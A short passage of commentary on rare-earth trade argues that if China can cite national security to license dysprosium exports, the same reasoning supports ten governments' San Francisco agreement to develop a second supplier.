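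Zhou also told Global Times that China's controls protect its national security. The ten governments gave the same reason for signing in San Francisco. If national security justifies licences for dysprosium, Zhang needs a better argument for why it cannot justify a second supplier.
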